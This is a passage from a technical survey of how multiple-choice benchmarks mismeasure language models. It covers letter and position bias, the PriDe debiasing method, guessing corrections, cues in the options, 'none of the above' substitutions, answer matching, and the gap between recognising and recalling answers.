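Researchers must also choose between a letter's raw probability and its share of the total probability of the letters they receive. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) calculates a model's confidence both ways and uses the share for its main results, but notes that neither measures the probability of the final answer line a model writes after reasoning.

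## How much does the score depend on the letter and its place?

Even if a researcher has scored the right token and the model was about to write a letter, a high score for A may have little to do with Mercury. The model may favour the letter A regardless of which option it labels (letter bias), or favour the first option in the list regardless of what it is (position bias).

In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) measured the combined effect of the letter and its place by moving the right answer to the same place in every MMLU question. LLaMA-30B scored 53.1% with the original order, 68.2% when the right answer was always A and 41.2% when it was always D. Falcon-40B-Instruct showed the opposite pattern, scoring 38.3% when the answer was always A and 69.1% when it was always D.

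A test will therefore overstate a model's ability if the right answers happen to fall where the model tends to choose. Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025), in *SCOPE*, put the right answers only in the places that Claude 3 Haiku tended to avoid, and its MMLU accuracy fell from 67.0% to 53.3%. Uneven answer keys are a real risk when models write the questions. Tang, Duan and Cai (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, found that Gemini 3 Pro tends to put the right answer at B or C, and that nearly all the models they tested underuse D.

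### Telling the letter from the place

The usual control is to shuffle the option texts while the letters stay in alphabetical order. This moves each text's letter and place together. If Mercury goes from the top of the list to the bottom, it also goes from A to D, and either change could lower its score. To separate the two, researchers have to print the letters out of order. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Selection Biases*, ran three tests, which would look like this on the planet question:

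| Test | New list, from top to bottom | What changes for Mercury |
|---|---|---|
| Relabel | D Mercury, C Venus, B Mars, A Neptune | Letter only |
| Reorder, letters attached | D Neptune, C Mars, B Venus, A Mercury | Place only |
| Reorder under fixed letters | A Neptune, B Mars, C Venus, D Mercury | Letter and place |

They recorded how often each change made a model choose a different option. The Llama 2 chat models' results on Winogrande, a commonsense test with two options per question, show how much the usual shuffle can hide:

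| Model | Relabel | Reorder, letters attached | Reorder under fixed letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 4.3% | 96.6% | 100% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 88.7% | 3.8% | 99.6% |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 96.3% | 20.1% | 100% |

A model that always chose the same place would score 0%, 100% and 100% on these tests, and one that always chose the same letter would score 100%, 0% and 100%. The 7B model's scores are close to those of pure position bias, and the 13B model's are close to those of pure letter bias. The usual shuffle, in the last column, gives nearly the same result for both. All three models scored at or slightly below guessing level on this test, so there was little knowledge to override the bias.

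Stronger models changed their answers less often. On MMLU, Google's PaLM 2 changed its answer on 15.9% of questions when the options were relabelled and on 25.6% when they were reordered but kept their letters. Across six tests, PaLM 2, Gemini Pro and GPT-3.5 were more sensitive to order than to letters in 17 of 18 comparisons.

Zheng and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion, that letter bias is the main cause. For each letter, they calculated the model's accuracy on questions where that letter was the right answer. They measured imbalance as the standard deviation of these accuracies, which is close to 0 for an unbiased model. For GPT-3.5 on MMLU, it was 5.5 points in the normal format. Scrambling the letters, so that B might label any place in the list, barely changed it (5.1), whereas removing the letters cut it to 1.0. If position bias were the main cause, scrambling should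 have evened out accuracy across the letters, and removing the letters should have left the imbalance between places intact.

That is good evidence for GPT-3.5, but it may not hold for other models. When Zheng and colleagues removed the letters for open-weight models, they had to score the option texts instead, so the scoring method changed along with the prompt. The imbalance also grew slightly for some models, from 7.5 to 9.6 for Llama-2-13B. Zheng and colleagues suggest that letter bias and position bias may have partly cancelled each other out. Similarly, Tang and colleagues found that when models wrote questions without letters, they put the right answer first more often.

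Jeong and colleagues also tried hiding the letters and shuffling the order of the options. Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy on MMLU was 67.6% normally, 67.1% without letters, 64.6% with a random order, and 23.8% with both changes. A fault in matching the model's replies to the answer key seems a more likely cause of the 23.8% than their interpretation, that the model could no longer use shortcuts. Neither change did much harm alone, and a model that knows any of the answers should beat guessing.

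Wei's and Zheng's teams probably disagree partly because they measured different things. A count of changed answers includes changes in no particular direction, while an imbalance between letters appears only if the model consistently favours some of them, so a model could change many answers when the options are reordered and still look balanced. Some changed answers may also come from the unfamiliar format rather than bias, since lists with letters out of order are rare in ordinary text, and GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by about three points when Zheng and colleagues scrambled the letters. In *GYROval*, a benchmark of cultural values, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) still describe the direction of the bias as disputed and its size as well established.

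### Splitting a score into bias and preference

Zheng and colleagues also devised a way to remove the bias without knowing the right answers. Their method, PriDe, assumes that a letter's probability is the product of two factors:

P(letter | question, order) = prior(letter) × preference(text shown at that letter) / Z

The prior is the model's lean towards that letter whatever it labels, the preference is what the model makes of the option text, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The method estimates the prior first and then divides it out:

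1. Ask the question once for each option, rotating the texts under the letters so that every text appears once at every letter. The planet question needs four prompts.
2. For each letter, average the logarithm of its probability over the prompts. Logarithms turn the product into a sum. Because every letter has labelled every text once, the texts add the same amount to each letter's average, and so does Z. Any difference between the averages must come from the prior.
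3. Apply a softmax to the averages, which gives the prior.
4. Divide each letter's observed probability by its prior and rescale the results to add up to 1. What remains is the preference for each text.

Take an invented question with two options, X and Y. The model gives A a probability of 0.70 when X comes first and 0.60 when Y comes first. It is easiest to work in log-odds, the logarithm of A's probability divided by B's, which is also the logit difference between them. If *a* is the pull of A and *x* is the preference for X, then

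a + x = ln(0.70 / 0.30) = 0.85

a − x = ln(0.60 / 0.40) = 0.41

so a = 0.63 and x = 0.22. As probabilities, the prior for A is 65% and the preference for X is 55.5%. A wins both times, yet the model barely prefers X.

A researcher who traced the logit difference of 0.85 back through the network, using only the prompt with X first, would mostly be explaining the pull of A, which makes up about three-quarters of that difference. Activation patching between the two prompts is less exposed to this problem because the pull of A is the same in both and cancels. The difference between the prompts (0.85 − 0.41 = 0.44) is twice the preference for X.

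The pull of A still combines the effects of letter and place, because A was at the top of the list in both prompts. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their prior contains position bias as well as letter bias. Relabelling the options can separate the two effects. Suppose the researcher puts B at the top and A below it, again trying both texts in each place, and the top option is now ahead by 0.23 on average. The pull of the top place plus that of the letter A is 0.63, and the pull of the top place minus that of the letter A is 0.23. So the place contributes 0.43 and the letter 0.20.

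Rotating the options in every question of a four-option test would take four times as much computation. PriDe avoids most of this by rotating only a sample, often 5% of the questions, and correcting the rest with the sample's average prior. On MMLU, this reduced LLaMA-30B's imbalance from 8.5 to 3.6 and raised its accuracy from 53.1% to 54.0%. Rotating every question and averaging each answer text's probability did better, with an imbalance of 3.2 and an accuracy of 57.2%. PriDe can also increase the imbalance of a model with little bias, as it did for Llama-2-70B, from 4.1 to 5.7.

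### When the two factors do not multiply

In the two-option example, the method has two measurements and two unknowns, so it will always fit perfectly, even if the model works in some other way. Four options make it possible to test the assumption, because four rotated prompts give twelve independent log-odds, three from each, and the method must fit them with only three numbers for the letters and three for the texts. If it can't reproduce all twelve log-odds, the assumption is wrong for that question.

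Because the factors are multiplied, the bias adds the same amount to the log-odds however strongly the model favors an option, so it changes the probabilities much more when they are nearly even than when one option is far ahead. Adding 0.63 to the log-odds raises a preference of 55.5% to 70%, but raises 95% only to about 97%. Two findings fit this pattern. Zheng and colleagues report that when PriDe changed an answer, the model had usually given its original choice a low probability. Wei and colleagues found that the three commercial models and Llama-2-70B changed their answers more often in the MMLU subjects where they were less accurate.

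But a model might instead ignore the options and pick A some of the time, say 20%, and choose X with 90% probability the rest of the time. Its probability for A is then 0.92 with X first (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9) and 0.28 with Y first (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1). PriDe would estimate the preference for X at about 84%, although the model chooses X 90% of the time when it considers the options. The estimate is wrong because the bias here adds to the probabilities instead of multiplying them, and two prompts alone aren't enough to detect the error.

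The method also assumes that the model's preference for an option's text doesn't depend on the order of the options. That is plainly false for options such as "none of the above" or "both of the first two", and it can be false for ordinary options too. Jeong and colleagues took the wrong option closest in meaning to the right answer and moved it away from that answer. Claude 3 Haiku's rate of choosing it fell from 42.2% to 33.4% (presumably a share of its errors, since its accuracy was about 67%). Rotation would not expose this effect very well, because it leaves most options next to the same neighbours. Testing all 24 orders of four options would expose it better, but would take six times as many runs as rotation.

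Applying an average prior to new questions assumes that the bias is similar for all of them. Zheng and colleagues found that priors transferred reasonably well between subjects, though accuracy sometimes dropped slightly when the subjects were very different, such as when they applied a prior from MMLU's humanities questions to school science. Jeong and colleagues estimate a model's bias from prompts with no meaningful content. This requires no test questions, but the bias on such prompts may differ from the bias on real questions.

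### Do larger models have less bias?

Most of these results come from models released in 2023 or earlier. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, tested eight newer ones, from Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters to DeepSeek-V4 with 1.6 trillion. They put the right answer to every MMLU question at A, then at B, C and D, and subtracted the lowest of the four accuracies from the highest. In English, the gaps in percentage points were:

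| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer, five examples | Step by step | Step by step, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
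| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

The smallest model is clearly the most biased, but above 8 billion parameters the table gives little support to Li and colleagues' conclusion that making models larger substantially reduces the bias. When answering directly, Qwen3-235B had nearly twice the gap of Qwen3-8B, and DeepSeek-V4 had five times the gap of the smaller DeepSeek-V3.2. GPT-5.2 had its largest gap with step-by-step examples, the format in which most other models did best.

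Asking for step-by-step reasoning had a more consistent effect, narrowing the gap for all five Qwen models and for DeepSeek-V4, in some cases to a quarter of its original size or less. Zheng and colleagues had seen almost no benefit from the same technique in GPT-3.5, whose imbalance on MMLU only fell from 5.5 to 4.5. Li and colleagues also found that the answer's place hardly affected DeepSeek-V3.2 in its thinking mode, where it writes a long chain of reasoning first.

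Worked examples in the prompt can introduce their own bias. Adding five raised Qwen3-1.7B's gap from 15.3 to 56.9 points and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 1.6 to 10.1. Li and colleagues suggest that the right answers in the examples may fall on some letters more often than others. If so, the model may be copying that pattern.

Results in English didn't carry over well to other languages, even with step-by-step prompting. The highest and lowest of Qwen3-32B's four accuracies differed by 2.9 points in English and 29.5 in Arabic, and GPT-5.2's differed by 3.6 in English and 20.8 in Chinese. DeepSeek-V4's gap was at most 3.4 points in all five languages. Gaps of a point or two mean little here, because chance alone would make the four accuracies differ somewhat.

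Despite its title, the paper can't distinguish position bias from letter bias, because the letters stayed in alphabetical order and the right answer's letter and place always moved together. Li and colleagues also graded the models' written answers, and some models with steady written answers may still have lopsided letter scores.

Older studies also disagree about the effect of model size. In Zheng and colleagues' tests on MMLU, the imbalance fell from 23.0 to 7.5 to 4.1 as the base Llama 2 models grew from 7 to 13 to 70 billion parameters, but it barely changed for the chat versions (13.5, 14.3 and 12.8). On CommonsenseQA, a five-option test, it fell from 15.2 to 9.8 to 3.1 for the same chat models. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that reordering the answers to survey questions had nearly twice as large an effect on the 13-billion-parameter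 Llama 2 (45.8) as on the 7-billion one (24.9). Larger models show less bias in some families and on some tests, but a researcher can't assume that a large model is free of it.

### Where GPT-2's preference for A comes from

Li and Gao (2024), in *Anchored Answers*, studied GPT-2, a family of small models from 2019 with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They used five tests with two to five options per question, and kept only questions whose right answer was not A. GPT-2 Large still chose A on 97.6% to 100% of them, and GPT-2 Small on 32% to 63%. The preference persisted when Li and Gao filled the questions with random characters or words, most strongly in the two largest models, so it doesn't depend on the content of the options.

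To find the source, they applied the logit lens to the output of each MLP and attention head at the prompt's last token, and calculated how much more each one raised the logit of A than that of the right letter. The largest contributions came from MLPs in later layers, such as layer 34 of 36 in GPT-2 Large. The last one or two MLPs shifted the balance towards the right letter, but not by enough to overcome A's lead.

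An MLP's output is a weighted sum of vectors fixed during training, which Li and Gao call value vectors. The prompt determines the weights. Li and Gao selected the value vectors that contributed most to the output and favoured A over the right letter by more than 4 logits. They then multiplied each one by the unembedding matrix to see which tokens it promotes. One vector in GPT-2 Large promotes "A", "An" and fragments such as "Aires". One in GPT-2 Medium promotes "a", "an", "another" and "something", and one in GPT-2 Small promotes "The", "This", "A" and "There". These lists suggest that part of the preference for A is unrelated to multiple-choice labels, since "A" is also one of the most common words in English and a likely way to begin a sentence after a colon.

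Li and Gao then edited individual value vectors:

new vector = old vector − 1 × (direction for A) + 8 × (direction for the right letter)

where a token's direction is its row in the unembedding matrix. After the edit, GPT-2 Large scored between 96.7% and 100% on all five tests, and the edits to some vectors in the small and extra-large models worked almost as well or better. GPT-2 Medium improved less.

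These accuracies don't measure what GPT-2 knows, because the edit uses the answer key. It subtracts a little of A's direction and adds eight times as much of the correct letter's, so a high score mostly means that the addition was large enough. Reducing the multiplier from 8 to 7 to 6 lowered GPT-2 Medium's accuracy on the ARC science questions from 56.8% to 43.0% to 29.3%. The test also left out questions whose answer is A, so suppressing that letter could not lower the score. A fairer test would only subtract A's direction and would include the questions whose answer is A.

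The edit shows that changing a single vector can change the letter GPT-2 produces. The evidence that these vectors cause the original bias comes from the logit-lens measurements, which capture only direct contributions to the output. Some attention heads may also contribute to the bias. Li and Gao show two heads in GPT-2 Small that attend more to the label A than to the correct label. However, swapping the attention weights of the two labels raised accuracy much less than editing the MLPs did, except on one two-option test with GPT-2 Medium.

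Li and Gao describe the preference for "A" as a positional bias, but they never relabelled the options. The value vectors promote the token "A" itself, which suggests a bias toward the letter. The attention heads could be responding to either the letter or its place at the top of the list.

### Survey answers that mostly reflect the format

Knowledge can outweigh the bias on an exam question, but survey questions have no right answer, so the model may have only a weak preference to counteract it. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) gave 43 models 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey. They applied a restricted softmax to the letter scores and treated the result as each model's distribution of answers.

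They measured how evenly a model spread its probability over the options, using normalised entropy, which is 0 if one option gets everything and 1 if all options get equal shares. For real Americans' answers, this entropy varies widely between questions. They divide almost equally between male and female, but most answer "no" when asked whether they have given birth in the past year. The base models' entropy hardly depended on the question but did depend on the model, and larger models spread their probability more evenly.

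Letter and order effects explain most of this. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested every possible order of the answers, or a large sample of orders for the longest questions and for OpenAI's models, and calculated how much more often than chance each model chose A. Every model was substantially biased toward A. The bias was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer, which sometimes gave nearly all their probability to one letter. Instruction-tuned models were about as biased as base models. The bias toward A remained when the researchers also varied where A appeared in the list, so it isn't only a bias toward the first position. With GPT-2, reversing the two answers to the question about sex would turn a mostly male simulated population into a mostly female one.

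When the researchers averaged each answer's probability over the different orders, the base models' probabilities came out almost exactly equal, whatever the question or the size of the model. A model that always chose A would give the same result, because each answer appears at A equally often, so the equal averages don't show that the models hold balanced views. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.99 when X comes first and 0.98 when Y comes first. Averaging X's two probabilities, 0.99 and 0.02, gives a preference for X of 50.5%, while PriDe's formula gives 59%. When the bias is this strong, the result depends largely on the method of correction, and we can't tell from the data which method is right.

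After averaging, instruction-tuned models' answers varied more from question to question but were still closer to an even split than to the census. GPT-4's answers were the most similar to the American population's, but they were closer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

This undermines the popular method of judging whose opinions a model represents by finding the social group whose survey answers are closest to the model's. If a model's answers are split nearly evenly on every question, the closest group will be whichever is most evenly divided. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in the census data and in three large opinion surveys. Earlier research had reported that base models best matched Americans who were on lower incomes, politically moderate, and Protestant or Roman Catholic. In the survey used for that research, those were the income,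 political and religious groups whose answers were closest to an even split.

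## Can a model pick the right letter without knowing the answer?

Even a model with no letter or position bias can choose Mercury without knowing that it has the shortest year. It might guess, which works a quarter of the time on a four-option question. It might use cues in the options, for instance by choosing the one least like the others. Here that would be Neptune, the only giant planet listed, which is wrong but would be right if the question asked for the longest year. Or the model might recognise Mercury in the list, but write "Venus" if asked the same question without options. People disagree about whether recognising the answer in this way counts as knowing it.

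### Correcting for guesses

The usual correction assumes that a model either knows the answer and always gets it right, or doesn't know it and guesses. If K is the share of questions it knows and g is how often its guesses succeed, then

accuracy = K + (1 − K) × g

K = (accuracy − g) / (1 − g)

For a model that scores 70% on a four-option test, g is 25% and K is (0.70 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 60%. The model answers 60 of every 100 questions from knowledge and guesses 10 of the other 40 correctly.

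Suppose the same model scores 50% when it sees the options without the question. If it guesses from the same cues whenever it doesn't know an answer, g is 50% and K is only 0.20 / 0.50 = 40%.

That lower figure depends on strong assumptions. The 50% is an average over all questions, but the formula requires the success rate on the questions the model can't answer from knowledge. If cues are more common in easy questions, that rate might be 35%, and K would be 54%. The model may also not use the cues when the prompt includes the question.

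Both versions treat knowledge as all or nothing. A model that could always rule out two options, but never choose between the other two, would score 50%. With g at 25%, the formula would put the share of answers the model knows at a third, though it knows none of them outright. The correction also gives only an average for the whole test, so it doesn't show whether the model knew the answer to the particular question a researcher is tracing.

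*Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) uses the same arithmetic in the other direction, starting from a model's accuracy without options and adding what it would gain by guessing. A model that answers 60% of questions correctly without options should score 70% with four options. A model that answers only 40% correctly should score 55%, so if it scored 70%, blind guessing couldn't explain the extra 15 points.

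### Answering with the question hidden

Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, tested whether models could pick the right letter from the options alone, without the question, after 5 to 25 worked examples in the same format. They tested Llama 2 70B, Falcon 40B, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-2 on MMLU, HellaSwag and the ARC science questions. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the model did significantly better than always choosing the most common right letter. The largest gain was 33 percentage points, for Llama 2 on HellaSwag, where it got 58.5% right. In HellaSwag, people wrote the right answers and a model wrote the wrong ones, so models may be able to identify the right answer by its style.

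The models could have memorised the tests. To check, Balepur and colleagues showed the question but made the options useless, for example by leaving them blank or printing the right answer next to all four letters. Accuracy rose above the baseline only once, and only slightly, so the models had probably not memorised which letter went with which question. But a model that had memorised the text of the right answers would also score no higher than the baseline on this check, and it could still pick out those answers with the question hidden.

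Some of the success came from comparing the options. On ARC and MMLU, models did worse when they judged each option separately as true or false than when they saw all four together. Models can also infer the question from the options. When the researchers had them write the missing question and then answer it, accuracy on ARC and MMLU was about the same as with the options alone. The researchers read 50 ARC cases in which Llama 2 reached the right answer this way. In 43, one of the options answered the question Llama 2 had written, and 42% of those 43 questions meant the same as the original.

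A model that reconstructs the question and answers it correctly shows some knowledge of the subject. The correction with g at 50% would count that answer as a lucky guess, so it can make K too low.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, measured how many cues the tests contain. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to find the right option without the question, then tested it on questions that it hadn't seen in training. The last column below applies the guessing correction to their results:

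| Test | Options per question | Accuracy from options alone | After correcting for blind guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4 | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder MMLU) | 10 | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level subjects) | 10 | 34% | 27% |
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 2 | 83% | 66% |
| GoldenSwag (a cleaned-up HellaSwag) | 4 | 93% | 91% |

An ordinary model may use far fewer of these cues. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B got 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone.

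Newer models can do well without such training. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, tested 12 models on ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA. With the question hidden, all 12 scored well above chance, and GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC. Reasoning before answering significantly improved accuracy in 25 of the 36 combinations of model and test when the question was visible, but only 15 when it was hidden.

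The researchers also read 180 of the models' reasoning traces on ARC. Some traces relied on shallow cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts about the options, ruled out false ones or tried to guess the question. When a model guessed the question, its guess matched the original 83% of the time if it chose the right option and 9% of the time if it chose a wrong one. GPT-5 could predict the chosen option from the trace more than 90% of the time, so the traces were consistent with the choices, though they may not describe how the models really chose.

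### Taking away the right answer

When the question is visible, a model can also reach the right letter by elimination. If it can rule out Venus, Mars and Neptune, it needs no information about Mercury. It may also choose the option that seems to fit best without being able to rule out the others.

Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, tested whether models could reject every wrong option. They replaced the right option with "None of the other answers", which then became the right answer. A model that knows that Mercury has the shortest year should notice that it is missing, while a model that picks the best fit may choose Venus. They used 13,346 MMLU questions and 950 questions from a Spanish university entrance exam that had never been public. The results in English included:

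| Model | MMLU, original | MMLU, answer replaced | Private exam, original | Private exam, answer replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 89% | 65% | 92% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72% | 60% | 60% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 58% | 85% | 69% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 40% | 87% | 53% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66% | 9% | 72% | 14% |

On average, models lost 57% of their original accuracy on MMLU and 50% on the private exam. Sánchez Salido and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on memorised associations, and take the larger loss on MMLU as a sign that its questions had leaked into the training data. But leaked questions can't explain most of the loss, since it was nearly as large on the private exam.

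GPT-3.5's 9% is too low for ignorance alone to explain, because random guessing would score about 25%. The model must have been biased against "none of the above", perhaps because the phrase is common in exams but seldom right. The drop in accuracy therefore combines a failure to reject wrong options with a bias against this one. A model with the opposite bias would score very well, because "none of the above" was the right answer to every altered question.

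Raman and colleagues dealt with this by making "No other option is correct" the right answer to only a quarter of the questions on a four-option test. In the rest, it replaced one of the wrong options. A 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 chose it 58% of the time when it was right and about 6% of the time when it was wrong. The model was therefore using the option selectively, but it still chose a false answer in 42% of the cases where the option was right. When the question was hidden, reasoning models chose the phrase 56% of the time on average, often because they suspected a trick. So not all models share GPT-3.5's reluctance to choose it.

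### Leaving out the options

Leaving out the options shows more directly how much a model depends on them. Raman and colleagues did this with 27 models and 15 tests. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they could see the options before reasoning. Nearly every model scored higher with the options than its free-form score plus blind guessing would predict.

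A model might work out an answer that isn't on the list and choose the closest option. But this accounted for only about 23% of the cases in which a reasoning model was right with the options and wrong without them. Grading may explain some of the gap, because a program compared each free-form answer with the answer key and could have rejected correct answers in unexpected wording.

Chandak and colleagues avoid most of that problem with a method they call answer matching. The model answers without seeing the options, and a second model decides whether that answer means the same thing as the reference answer. They tested the method on the hardest questions from MATH, a set of competition problems whose answers a program can check reliably. They measured agreement with the program using Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement by chance.

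For answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a matching model with 1.7 billion parameters reached a π of 0.97. The much larger DeepSeek-V3 reached 0.98 when given the reference answer but 0.72 when judging without it. Multiple choice reached 0.26, and ranking the option texts by their probability, without showing them in the prompt, reached 0.07.

Guessing can't account for the 0.26. Qwen's free-form accuracy, measured by answer matching, was about 52%. If the model had chosen correctly whenever it could produce the answer, and guessed among four options otherwise, it would have scored 64% and π would have been about 0.75. In 85% of the actual disagreements between the two formats, the model got the multiple-choice version right and the free-form version wrong.

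For questions with less tidy answers, Chandak and colleagues hand-graded 800 responses from four leading models to questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult graduate-level science questions. The best answer-matching models agreed with the human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other, while multiple-choice scores agreed with them much less. Because the graders judged whether free-form answers were correct, this shows that multiple choice is a poor measure of what a model can produce, though it might still be a good measure of what a model can recognise.

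The format also changed the models' rankings. On MMLU-Pro, Gemma-3 27B and a version of Llama 70B trained on DeepSeek R1's outputs fell when models had to answer without seeing the options, while GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku were among those that rose. On GPQA-Diamond, accuracy fell by over 20% across models, and the best model scored 60%. But these comparisons cover only questions that have a single answer and make sense without the options. Selecting them removed more than half of the questions and skewed the rest towards science and mathematics.

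Removing the answer options doesn't always change how models rank. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) asked six chatbots 150 questions about the news, first with five answer options and then with none. Accuracy fell by about 11% for Gemini 3 Pro, 15% for GPT-5 and 22% for GPT-4o-mini, but the main comparisons between models held. The questions all came from one day, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

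Questions with faulty answer keys provide particularly clear evidence. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) gave three frontier models the same problems both as multiple-choice questions and as calculations to carry out. An audit flagged the answer keys of 19 of the 67 problem templates as defective. Removing those templates raised accuracy by 6 to 18 points on the calculations but by only 2 to 6 points on multiple choice. The models had evidently been choosing the answer marked correct in many cases where a sound calculation would not have produced it. Even with the faulty templates removed and scores corrected for chance, the models did 12 to 27 points better on multiple choice.

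### Recognising an answer and recalling it

A model may fail to produce an answer that is stored in its weights. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish facts a model lacks from facts it has stored but cannot access. They wrote ten questions or prompts about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and sampled eight responses to each one from each of 13 models.

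They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when shown the original Wikipedia passage, cut off just before the answer. The model had to either continue the text or answer a question about it, and it passed if more than half of its gradable responses to either prompt were right. They counted the model as knowing the fact only if it passed all four of the ordinary questions, which came without the passage or any options. Two of these asked about the fact in the same direction as the Wikipedia text, and two reversed it. For example, one question asks which bassist formed the band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. The reversed question names the bassist, Bobby Paterson, and asks for the band.

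GPT-5 and Gemini 3 models encoded 95–98% of the facts, but failed to recall 25–33% of them when they didn't write out their reasoning first (the paper's results section gives 26–34%). When they did, they still failed on 11–12%. Part of the gap comes from the definitions, since a model had to pass only one of two prompts to count as encoding a fact, but all four questions to count as knowing it. Still, the models clearly encoded many facts that they couldn't reliably recall when asked.

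Reversed questions were harder when models had to answer without options. Among the facts it had encoded, GPT-5 passed 82.9% in the original direction and 74% in reverse. When Calderon and colleagues offered four options, nine of the 13 models did better on the reversed questions, and the other four did about equally well in both directions. The researchers conclude that the models had learned the connection in both directions but couldn't always retrieve it.

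The choice of wrong options might explain some of this. In the paper's example, the reversed question mentions Friends Again and then lists it as an option, so a careful reader can rule it out. The wrong options for the bassist include two of the band's other founders, who seem harder to rule out. If other questions followed this pattern, the options would have made the reversed questions easier.

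Lucky guesses are a smaller concern. The researchers shuffled the options so that the right answer appeared twice in each position. A model guessing at random would get more than half of the eight answers right only about 3% of the time, although one that consistently preferred the same option text would pass whenever that text was right. The models generated their choices as text and the researchers didn't measure the letter logits, so the result doesn't show that the logits would behave the same way.

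In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models from four families on invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease. During training, they asked each model either to state the answer or to judge whether a proposed answer was right. The models learned to judge answers before they could produce them. When they then trained the models on unrelated facts, the ability to produce the earlier answers collapsed, while the ability to judge them declined more slowly.

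After the researchers trained the models on a changed version of a fact, the models stopped producing the old answer but still accepted it as correct alongside the new one. A model could therefore pick either answer on a multiple-choice question that listed both, even if it would always write the new one.

They found a similar gap in GPT 5.4. When asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, it was right 50% of the time. When shown a score, it accepted the right one 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. Suppose it has to choose between one right score and one wrong one, and judges them independently. It will accept only the right score in 70% of cases (0.80 × 0.88) and only the wrong one in 2.4%. In the remaining 27%, it will accept both or neither. If it guesses in those cases, it will choose correctly 84% of the time overall. The guessing correction for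 two options would then give K = 68%, well above the 50% of scores the model could produce. K can therefore include answers that a model recognises but cannot produce.

### The case for multiple choice

These answers arguably belong in K, because recognition is also knowledge. People often ask a model to check a claim or choose between candidates, which only requires telling right answers from wrong ones. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David et al., 2025) defines a model's knowledge of a question as the share of all pairs of a right and a wrong answer in which the model scores the right one higher. In three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the probability of judging an answer "True" ranked answers better than the probability of writing it.

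On this definition, whether a model knows an answer still depends on which wrong answers it is compared with. Gekhman and colleagues point out that a model can know that one answer is wrong without knowing which is right. They asked Gemma 2 9B which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus whose model number is also the name of a BMW engine. The model had a 76% chance of writing "BMW" and about a 1% chance of writing "Volvo". When it judged candidates one at a time, it gave both "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" a 98% probability of being true, and "Stellantis" almost none. The model would therefore seem to know who made the bus if Stellantis were the only alternative offered, but not if BMW Group were.

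Carefully chosen distractors (wrong options) can also remove some of the cues. In one ARC question, the options for demonstrating a heat-releasing reaction were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. With the question hidden, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because it was the only thing not found in a kitchen. When Balepur and colleagues changed the engine to a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle. This is a single example, but the change follows standard advice for exam writers to make the options similar in kind.

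Adding more distractors is a less reliable remedy. Raman and colleagues found that, after correcting for the number of options, nearly all ordinary models got less from the options alone on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU. Yet in Chandak's experiment, the corrected figure rose from 19% to 34%. A likely reason is that GPT-4 Turbo wrote the extra distractors for MMLU-Pro. A model trained on thousands of them could learn to spot their style, while a model without that training would have had less chance to learn it.

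Raman and colleagues found that multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to free-form performance if models did all their reasoning before they saw the options, then picked a letter in a single token. For the letter choice, the researchers tried two slightly different prompt endings and kept whichever gave the right letter the higher probability, which may have raised the scores a little. The procedure doesn't work for models that always reason before they answer, because they can start reasoning again once they see the options.

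## Which parts of a model produce the letter?

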